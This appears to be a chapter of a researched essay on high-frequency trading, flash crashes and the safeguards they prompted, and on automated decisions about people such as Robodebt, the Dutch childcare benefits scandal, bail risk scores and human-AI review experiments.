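The best evidence on batch auctions comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which held one every five seconds until March 2020, then moved to continuous trading, as other exchanges had. According to the exchange, it had been the only major market to run such auctions throughout regular trading (BloombergQuint, *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*). *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 of the exchange's largest stocks with Korean stocks before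 and after the change.

Market makers' losses to faster or better-informed traders rose substantially, as the model predicts. Their other costs and profits, which investors also pay for through the spread, fell, but by less, so trading became more expensive overall. This increase came from frequently traded stocks, while in the least traded ones the two effects cancelled out. Trading volume rose, probably because sniping creates trades. Prices became more accurate on some measures and less accurate on others.

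Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and reaches the opposite conclusion, reporting narrower spreads, more volume and more stable prices after the switch. Citadel Securities is a market maker with a commercial interest in continuous trading. Both comparisons have to separate the effects of the new system from those of the pandemic, which began in the same weeks as the switch. Indriawan and colleagues chose Korea partly because its response to the pandemic resembled Taiwan's, and they got the same results using periods further from its onset. Their study is the stronger of the two, though Taiwan's auctions ran every five seconds, an interval 50 times longer than Budish and colleagues suggested.

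Exchanges could end the race by adopting batch auctions, but they have had little reason to, and competition with one another discourages it. They earn fees on volume, and Indriawan and colleagues found that continuous trading increases it. They also profit from selling speed, and *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), a paper on trading delays in blockchain markets, gives this as the reason they don't adopt batch auctions. By 2021 only one American exchange operator, Cboe, had approval to run batch auctions, on one of its smaller exchanges, and it planned to keep continuous trading alongside them.

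Speed bumps, which briefly delay some or all messages before the exchange handles them, have been more popular because they are easier to add. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) reports that exchanges have adopted them widely and that the evidence on their effects is mixed, partly because their designs differ.

In 2017 NYSE Amex, a smaller American exchange, delayed messages in both directions by a total of 700 microseconds. Ibikunle and colleagues estimate that, relative to stocks listed elsewhere, liquidity-demanding HFT fell by 2.8% and liquidity-supplying HFT by 4.6%. They cite another study that found wider spreads after the change. The delay seems to have reduced the trading that helps investors more than the trading that harms them.

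TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, had tried a more selective design in 2015. It delayed orders that would trade immediately against standing offers but let some market makers' messages through without delay, which gave those market makers time to cancel their offers. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that fast market makers on Alpha earned more, at the expense of market makers elsewhere and overall market quality. But *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), published by the Bank of Canada, found no evidence that the redesign affected trading costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the delay.

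The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a similar one-sided delay, but the SEC did not approve it. Greenwich Associates, a consultancy, believes this was largely because the delay discriminated against one group of traders while Regulation NMS would have protected the exchange's quotations. Regulation NMS, which had pushed exchanges to automate, thus also made it harder for this exchange to add a delay.

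The most favourable evidence for delaying orders comes from Betfair, a betting exchange that has delayed bets for more than a decade. *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* reports that longer delays led to narrower spreads and more betting. Betfair's customers may have had fewer alternatives than share traders, who can send their orders to another exchange within milliseconds.

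A newer approach is to sell the first place in the queue. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) studies a blockchain trading platform where traders bid for priority instead of paying for faster equipment. In the five-firm example, the snipers' spending would go to the platform rather than being wasted on equipment, but investors would be no better off unless the platform passed the money on to them.

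### What people decided instead

Nobody can approve a trade that takes a few microseconds, so people at these firms have to make their decisions before or after it. They choose markets and strategies, limit how many shares a program may hold or how much it may lose, and decide when to switch it off.

That last decision is hard because a program that works properly still loses often. In about 20% of the races in London, the winner would have lost money if it had valued the trade one second later. Aquilina and colleagues also report that the chief executive of Virtu, a large HFT firm, said only around 51% to 52% of its trades were profitable. A supervisor therefore learns almost nothing from a single loss. It takes many trades to tell a faulty program from an unlucky one, and a fast program can make those trades before anyone has looked at the first results.

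Some slower firms survived. In London, participants outside the six leading firms still supplied 58% of the liquidity that others took in races. Aquilina and colleagues found that suppliers lost money on these trades but earned a little on trades outside races, whether or not they were among the fastest firms. This fits the last row of the table above, where a slow market maker breaks even because it loses every race but pays nothing for speed. But these participants were slow only compared with the leaders, and the London records don't show that a market maker could still survive by changing its prices by hand.

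Investors who hold shares for years were under much less pressure. Half a basis point on each trade hardly affects a pension fund that trades rarely, so the fund can keep letting people decide which companies to own. It can also trade away from the fastest markets. O'Connor reports that more than half of American share trading now takes place off the exchanges, and that private venues with features such as deliberate matching delays are growing quickly, although market makers are becoming more active on private venues too.

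## Crashes at machine speed and the safeguards they brought, 2010 to 2024

Trading programs act faster than their supervisors can, so a fault or a badly chosen rule can do a lot of damage before anyone steps in. This happened across the American stock market on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Share indices, already down over 4% from the previous day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by SEC and CFTC staff. The event became known as the Flash Crash, and people now use the term for any very large price move that happens and mostly reverses within minutes.

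### A sell order tied to volume

The fall began in Chicago, in the market for the E-mini, an electronically traded future on the S&P 500 index. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time, and the whole order took about 20 minutes. The company had made a sale at least as large on one day in the previous twelve months. On that day it had combined manual trading with algorithms that used price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

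A rule of this kind keeps a large order from standing out by selling a fixed share of volume. It relies on heavy trading meaning that there are plenty of buyers, which is usually true. But on 6 May, much of the trading was fast firms selling the same contracts to one another. Suppose the program sells 100 contracts to one firm, which sells them to a second, which sells them to a third. Volume is now 300, so the program can sell another 27 contracts instead of 9, although nobody has bought any to keep.

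According to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, traders exchanged 73,880 contracts between 2:30 and 2:35, and 247,653 between 2:40 and 2:45. At 9% of volume, the program's target would have risen from about 6,600 contracts in five minutes to about 22,300. As prices fell, trading increased, which raised the program's target, and the extra selling pushed prices down further.

The fast firms could not absorb all this selling. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used the exchange's confidential records to identify accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. The 16 most active, which they call High Frequency Traders, never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, investors taking longer-lasting positions were trying to sell about 30,000 more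 contracts than similar investors wanted to buy. Arbitrageurs bought much of the difference and, as in the 1980s, passed the selling on to the New York stock market.

Soon the fast firms were selling too. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

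At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, as they did automatically whenever the next trades would have moved the price by more than 6 index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new price. Buyers returned, and the price stabilised and began to rise. The mutual fund company's program kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51.

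Individual shares did worse. Many market makers had set their systems to stop automatically after unusual price moves so that a person could check the data. Some then widened their spreads, and others withdrew. The only bids left for orders to sell at any price were stub quotes. Market makers had posted these bids, at absurd prices such as one cent, to meet a formal duty to quote, and never expected anyone to accept them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were close to where they had started.

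Thirteen minutes passed between the start of the order and the pause, long enough for someone at the mutual fund company to stop the program by hand. The last stage took seconds, so only an automatic pause could have interrupted it.

### The dispute over causes

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, nearly six times the 6,000 that Kirilenko and colleagues found to be the most all the market makers, fast and slow, ever held together. One objection to the official account is that the sell order was too small, since the program's sales were only about 7% of the volume since 2:30. But volume is a poor comparison when fast firms keep reselling the same contracts.

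Critics also disputed how the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would have put less pressure on prices than accepting the remaining bids. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen that found the program did both in about equal parts.

Whether high-frequency traders share the blame for the crash depends partly on what one expects of them. Kirilenko and colleagues measured second by second how these traders' holdings changed with prices, and found the same pattern during the crash on 6 May as on the three previous days. The traders tended to buy in the same second that the price rose and sell in the same second that it fell. The slower market makers, however, changed their behaviour. High-frequency traders also kept trading on 6 May, when their share of volume fell from 34% to about 29% but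 total volume more than doubled.

This counts against the idea that high-frequency traders suddenly began trading against the market or left it, but it doesn't show that they were harmless. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while prices fell much further. Selling quickly to keep holdings small may do little harm on a normal day, when other buyers are waiting, but make a crash worse when they aren't. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim to show cause and effect, since prices and holdings influence each other. They also point out that nobody in the E-mini market was obliged to keep quoting.

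Other researchers put more weight on fragmented markets. American shares trade on many venues, each with its own order book, so when buyers became scarce, a seller could easily run out of them on any one venue. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Madhavan (2012) found that the exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange) whose prices fell to stub quotes tended to be those with the most fragmented trading. Fragmentation can help explain the wild prices in individual shares, but it can't explain the fall in the E-mini, which trades on only one exchange.

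In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded the E-mini from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead others about supply or demand. On 6 May 2010, his program kept large offers to sell a few steps above the market price and moved them as the price moved, so that they looked real but rarely traded. Prosecutors estimated that these orders at times made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell in the order book. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

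Visible offers on that scale could have discouraged buyers and helped push prices down through the early afternoon. But he used the same methods on many other days without a crash, and he had switched the program off a few minutes before the pause, with the steepest part of the fall still to come. He seems to have been at most a contributor. When CFTC and SEC staff reported on the crash nearly five months later, in 2010, they did not mention him, which suggests how difficult it was to reconstruct even one afternoon of trading.

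Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Traders were already nervous about Europe, and buyers were scarce, when the mutual fund company's sell order arrived. The order is still the most convincing trigger, because it was large, it ignored price, and its rule made it sell faster as conditions got worse. No evidence suggests that a rival forced the company to sell this way. Competition matters more on the other side of the trade, where market making had passed to firms that survived by holding small positions very briefly.

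### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 had a much simpler cause. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. It had written new code so its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which opened that day, only four weeks after the SEC approved it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years.

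Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 developers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if activated.

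The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete that old function, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

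When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received customers' orders with the reused setting and began to send orders without stopping. Staff saw a large position building up in a holding account, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alarms, did not show the limits for each account, and fell behind when volume was high. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

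Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, having first reported a loss of $440 million.

The holding account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could block orders. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. At that rate, a working limit would have stopped the orders in under a second, faster than any human supervisor could have.

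A supervisor could still have prevented most of the loss by disconnecting the router in the first few minutes, even without knowing what was wrong. Knight had no procedure for this, so its engineers tried to find the fault while the system kept trading.

The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the whole event. The opening date gave Knight a reason to hurry, but the check would have taken little time, so haste explains only part of the failure. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to make real offers and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send faulty orders.

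Other traders bore some of the cost. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while prices moved by over 10%. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

### Treasuries, sterling and a mistyped order

Prices can also jump and reverse without any known fault. This happened on 15 October 2014 to US Treasury bonds, which are among the most heavily traded securities in the world. The ten-year bond's yield, which falls when the bond's price rises, dropped sharply between 9:33 and 9:39 a.m. and was back up by 9:45. Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues note in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15* that there was no apparent news. Slightly disappointing retail figures had come out an hour earlier.

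On October 15, 2014, the Treasury yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points but closed only 0.06 points below its opening level, according to the law firm Proskauer. Five American agencies investigated jointly and did not find a single clear cause (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*, 2015). Fast trading firms had kept quoting but for smaller amounts, while bank dealers had moved their quotes further from the market price.

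The pound fell about 9% against the dollar just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, then quickly regained most of it. *The sterling "flash event" of 7 October 2016*, a report by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, attributes the fall to several factors. Few sterling dealers were at work at that hour. Banks that had sold options on the pound had to sell more pounds as it fell, to limit their own risk. Investors had also left stop-loss orders, instructions to sell once the price reaches a set level.

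Both kinds of selling increase as the price falls, as portfolio insurance did. Nobody needed to make a mistake for this to happen. Chris Salmon of the Bank of England, in his speech *Market Functioning* (2017), described withdrawals from the market by "both human and automated traders". Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later found, in *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, that investment banks and other dealers had made the fall worse by leaving the market. Human dealers had also left in 1987, and automation has mainly made this happen faster.

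On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly typed this value into the field for the number of units, according to the law firm Foot Anstey's *Citigroup issued with £61M fine for human error*. This created a $444 billion order. The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error* reports that a pop-up window showed warnings, but the trader could override it without scrolling down to read them all.

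Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order and sent the other $189 billion to a trading algorithm, according to the FCA. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe, less than 1% of what it had received, before the trader cancelled the rest. It sold so little because it was instructed to spread the order over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to notice the mistake. The mutual fund company's program in 2010 had no such limit on its speed.

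Two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. Having a trader in the loop had added very little protection, and the automatic check let through more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

### What each safeguard can stop

After the Flash Crash, the SEC worked with exchanges on automatic pauses for single stocks before its staff had finished investigating the crash. Since 2013 American exchanges have instead used a system of price bands called Limit Up-Limit Down. For most of the trading day, shares in the largest companies cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, no trade can take place below $38. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

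Price bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010. The SEC also banned stub quotes. Price bands protect a market from extreme prices, but they don't stop a firm from ruining itself by trading at ordinary ones. Knight's orders covered 154 stocks and moved many of them too little to reach a band.

The SEC adopted the safeguard relevant to Knight, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to block faulty or duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach an exchange. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The rule had applied to Knight for over a year when Knight's router failed. Five months before the failure, its chief executive had signed a certificate that mistakenly referred only to "processes" for complying, rather than stating that the controls complied, and he had not noticed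 the error. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

The European Union's MiFID II, a set of financial market rules that took effect in January 2018, requires firms that use trading algorithms to test them before use, monitor them in real time, and have a kill switch that can cancel all of the firm's outstanding orders at once. A kill switch would help in a case like Knight's, where staff knew something was wrong but not what. It can't reverse completed trades, so using it after 20 minutes would still have left Knight with billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

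Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, found in its *Final Notice* (2024) that Citigroup had breached the requirement for effective systems and risk controls in algorithmic trading. It was the authority's first enforcement action under these rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024). As with Knight, the rule already existed but the firm had not implemented it properly.

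| What goes wrong | Example | Safeguards that can help | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad rule | The sell program of 2010 | Testing in unusual markets, a limit on price or speed | Cover conditions that no tester imagined |
| A bad deployment | Knight Capital, 2012 | A second check, pre-trade limits, a kill switch | Undo trades already made |
| A person's mistake | Citigroup, 2022 | Limits that nobody can dismiss with a click | Catch errors of a plausible size |
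| Feedback between systems | Futures and shares in 2010 | Pauses across linked markets | Remove the reasons to sell |
| Buyers who withdraw | Sterling, 2016 | Price bands and pauses | Make anyone buy |

Caution can create an externality too, because safeguards that protect one firm can conflict with those that protect the market. Each market maker in 2010 was prudent to stop its system when prices looked wrong, but when many of them stopped at once, sellers had almost nobody left to trade with. A kill switch has the same drawback if a hundred firms use it in the same minute.

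### Halts in August 2015 and March 2020

Price bands had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese stocks. Many stocks in New York opened late or far below Friday's prices. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds that day, most of them in exchange-traded funds.

A market maker prices such a fund by adding up the value of the shares the fund holds. If a fund holds 100 companies and 30 of them have not opened or are in a pause, the market maker has to guess the value of those 30 and can't trade them to offset its risk. It then offers a much lower price for the fund or stops quoting. The fund's price falls to the lower limit of its price band and the fund pauses too, which makes it harder to price anything that depends on the fund. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded more than 20% below Friday's close, while the index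 was down little more than 5%.

Each pause made sense for the stock or fund it covered, but together the pauses removed prices that traders needed to value everything else. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause, so that a stock or fund would be less likely to reopen and immediately pause again. A pause may also have made sterling harder to value in 2016, when an automatic stop in Chicago's currency futures interrupted a price that many dealers relied on.

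As the pandemic spread in March 2020, market-wide circuit breakers stopped all American share trading for 15 minutes on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each time, the S&P 500 had fallen by 7%, the first threshold. Regulators had lowered the threshold to that level after the Flash Crash, which was too small to trigger the old breakers. Because every stock stopped at once, market makers did not have to value a fund while only some of the stocks it held were trading. Trading resumed in an orderly way, and the index never reached the second threshold, a fall of 13%.

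The halts did not end the decline, though no one can know what would have happened without them. The index closed 12% lower on 16 March. Investors had learned something important about the economy, and a 15-minute pause gave them no reason to change their minds. The halts also did not apply outside normal trading hours. On some nights the futures hit their own 5% limit and could fall no further, so traders looked to an index fund that was still trading to see how low shares might open.

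Circuit breakers also covered only part of the financial system. In the same weeks, even US Treasury bonds became difficult to sell at a reasonable price. A trading halt can give buyers time to return, but in this market the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had to buy about $1 trillion of bonds to restore order.

### Why these losses were recoverable

Investors in 2010 recovered much of what they lost partly because exchanges could cancel trades. The exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from the earlier level, so someone who had sold a share for a cent got it back. The cutoff was arbitrary, since someone who had sold at half price got nothing. In Knight's case, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight had to bear the rest of its losses and needed $400 million from outside investors within days to survive. It merged with a competitor the next year.

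Halts were possible because trading passes through a few exchanges that can stop it. Stopping a market for five seconds or 15 minutes also does little harm in itself, since most people who want to sell a share can wait. Currency dealing has no central exchange, so nobody could have stopped all trading in sterling in 2016.

Prices rebounded because the companies had not changed. A firm that was worth $40 a share at 2:40 was still worth about $40 at 2:50, so anyone who noticed could profit by buying at $20, and that buying helped correct the price. The same was true of sterling, and the BBC's *No single factor behind sterling flash crash, BIS says* reports that traders suffered no significant losses overall. The losses were also financial, so one party could repay another, and exchanges had a record of every trade.

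Other decisions may have few of these features. If a hiring program wrongly rejects an applicant, no price reveals the error and no one profits from finding it. The applicant may never learn that a program was involved. By the time anyone discovers the fault, the employer has hired someone else, and other employers using the same program may have made thousands of similar mistakes. There is no exchange to pause the program everywhere or cancel its decisions. Pausing a system that allocates hospital beds or controls a power grid can also do harm, because patients and customers can't wait as a seller of shares can. If a decision kills someone, it can't be reversed the way a trade can.

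## Automated decisions about people and the test of human review, 2010 to 2026

A trading firm usually discovers a faulty program through its own losses, often within minutes, but an organisation that automates decisions about people can take years to discover a fault because other people bear the losses. Such organisations are also motivated less by rivalry than by cost and caseload. A welfare office can't lose its clients to a faster welfare office, but it may have far more files than its staff can read. Unlike some firms in the two-firm game, it would survive if it chose not to automate. The usual protection against bad automated decisions is human review, so it matters a great deal whether reviewers improve the decisions.

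### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Department of Human Services designed the Robodebt scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures cover a whole year. The scheme relied on income averaging, which spread the yearly figure evenly over the year and treated the result as the person's actual earnings.

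Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then earns nothing for six months and claims benefits. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore treats her as earning that amount while on benefits, and generates a demand to repay money she was entitled to. An expert who reported on averaging for the later Royal Commission called the practice "completely flawed" in The Conversation, since many recipients don't have stable earnings. The system worked as designed, unlike Knight Capital's router, but its rule was wrong.

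*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a Royal Commission, estimated that the Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Royal Commission found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019. A class action settlement followed in 2020, worth A$1.2 billion according to The New Daily (2023). The government also cut to zero the debts it had calculated by averaging people's income.

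The Dutch tax authority used a risk-detection algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. It wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as deliberate frauds. Families came under suspicion for minor errors such as sending documents late (DutchNews (2023)), and the authority counted dual nationality as a risk factor, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Many had to repay thousands of euros. The scandal brought down Mark Rutte's third cabinet in January 2021.

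Dutch officials reviewed the cases that the algorithm selected, but *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the officials received no information about why a case had a high risk score. The algorithm was only part of the problem, because people had chosen the harsh repayment rules. The official figures for 2015 to 2020 cited in DutchNews' *Over 1,100 children of childcare benefit victims taken into care* (2021) don't show how many of the children would have gone into care anyway. But if the scandal caused even some of those separations, a refund could not undo them.

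Repairing the financial harm has been difficult too. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (June 2026) described a newspaper investigation based on seven sources and internal documents. The investigation alleged that the finance ministry had paid €30,000 or more to each of at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. After the Flash Crash, exchanges could cancel the worst trades, but the Dutch ministry had to work out years later what should have happened to each family.

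### Nursing care and American health insurers

Competition is a more plausible motive for the insurers that sell Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. The government pays them a largely fixed amount for each member, so an insurer that spends less on care can offer lower premiums or more benefits than its rivals.

In November 2023, the families of two deceased members sued one of these insurers, UnitedHealth. They allege that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long patients should need nursing care, and stopped paying based on those estimates even when doctors disagreed. They also allege that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, because patients who appeal against a denial win about nine times in ten. Even if patients do win that often, their success rate is a poor measure of the algorithm's error rate, since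 only a tiny share of patients appeal and they may have the strongest cases. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge let the claims for breach of contract go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true.

A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase doesn't show that an algorithm caused the refusals, that the patients needed the care, or that UnitedHealth automated because a rival had.

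### The case for letting a program decide on bail

Human decisions also harm people, and a good program could reduce that harm, even though these cases can make automation look like a way to save money at the expense of people with little power. The strongest evidence for this benefit comes from bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. The decision depends largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released.

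In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of about 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a program to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, the only risk New York law allowed judges to consider. The program used the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but not race. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants it rated as the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear and the police re-arrested 62.7%.

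Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated letting the program decide. It could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more failures to appear. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time. Keeping the decision with judges therefore also harms people who would otherwise avoid jail, most of whom have not been convicted of the crime in question.

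Researchers running a simulation like this know how released defendants behaved, but not how jailed defendants would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. If cases are assigned at random, the two judges should see similar defendants. The program can then choose 10 more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, and researchers can compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. By this test, stricter judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing 48.2% as many additional people as they did.

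The program would release some people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues also had to assume that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If judges had noticed signs of danger that were missing from the data, the 24.7% figure is too favourable to the program. The simulation also replaces the judge entirely, whereas most courts give the judge a score and let the judge decide.

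### What judges in Virginia did with risk scores

Virginia began giving judges risk scores for some offenders in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below and just above the score at which the recommendation changed. The two groups were nearly identical, so differences in their sentences show the effect of the recommendation. Those just below the cutoff, for whom the guidelines recommended an alternative to prison, were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

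Judges were therefore paying attention to the scores, but they followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep someone out of prison. Overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend but whom courts have long considered less to blame. After Virginia introduced the scores, the chance of imprisonment for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

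A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly and thought jail was wrong for someone of that age. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier studies may therefore have overestimated how often judges err, which complicates the case for automating bail. But judges' discretion didn't always protect defendants. In the courts that responded most to risk scores, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high score.

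### Radiologists and the problem of counting evidence twice

Diagnosis is a clearer test of human review than sentencing, because doctors and programs should have the same goal. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with or without a program's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

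The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Predictions made with high confidence improved their accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it. Seeing the clinical history, which the program did not have, did improve it, so the radiologists had useful information to add.

They seem to have given the program's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own judgement. Suppose half of the patients in a group have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 70% chance, and the program also gives 70% because of the same shadow. If the two estimates were independent evidence, the chance would be about 84%. Since both are based on the same shadow, the second adds little.

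Agarwal and colleagues calculate that cases are usually best given either to the program or to an unassisted radiologist, and only rarely to a radiologist who can see the program's prediction. Their program dates from 2019, so its accuracy is out of date, but the radiologists' mistakes may persist. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which people also gave AI advice too little weight.

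### Results across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system performed separately and together. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

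Hedges' *g*, the standard measure in such reviews, expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare experiments with different scales. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. An organisation that cared only about measured performance would therefore have done better, on average, to use the stronger of the two alone.

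When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI alone did better, adding a person made results worse by 0.54. One research team ran the same experiment on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement.

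Human review can help with a weak program and do harm with a strong one. For example, a hypothetical reviewer might catch half of a program's errors but also overturn 4% of its correct decisions. If the program makes few errors, the reviewer can introduce more errors than they catch.

| Program's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors the reviewer corrects | New errors the reviewer makes | Errors left |
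|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 32 | 132 |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 38 | 63 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, but the better program makes fewer errors for the reviewer to catch and more correct decisions that the reviewer could wrongly overturn. Review may still be worthwhile in the second row if some errors are more serious than others. For example, a reviewer who looks only at proposed dismissals may sometimes keep an employee who should have been dismissed, but will not cause an extra wrongful dismissal.

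Most of the systems in the 2024 review are now old, and few were generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only small samples of that work, so individual errors are likely. But the pattern was the same in both reviews, which cover almost entirely different studies.

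The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Other features of those experiments may explain this association, but it fits Agarwal and colleagues' advice to divide the cases between people and AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that people and AI work best together when their information overlaps little. It also predicts that this advantage disappears as the AI improves, and that full automation becomes more accurate than collaboration. If this is right, the accuracy argument for human review will weaken in many jobs.

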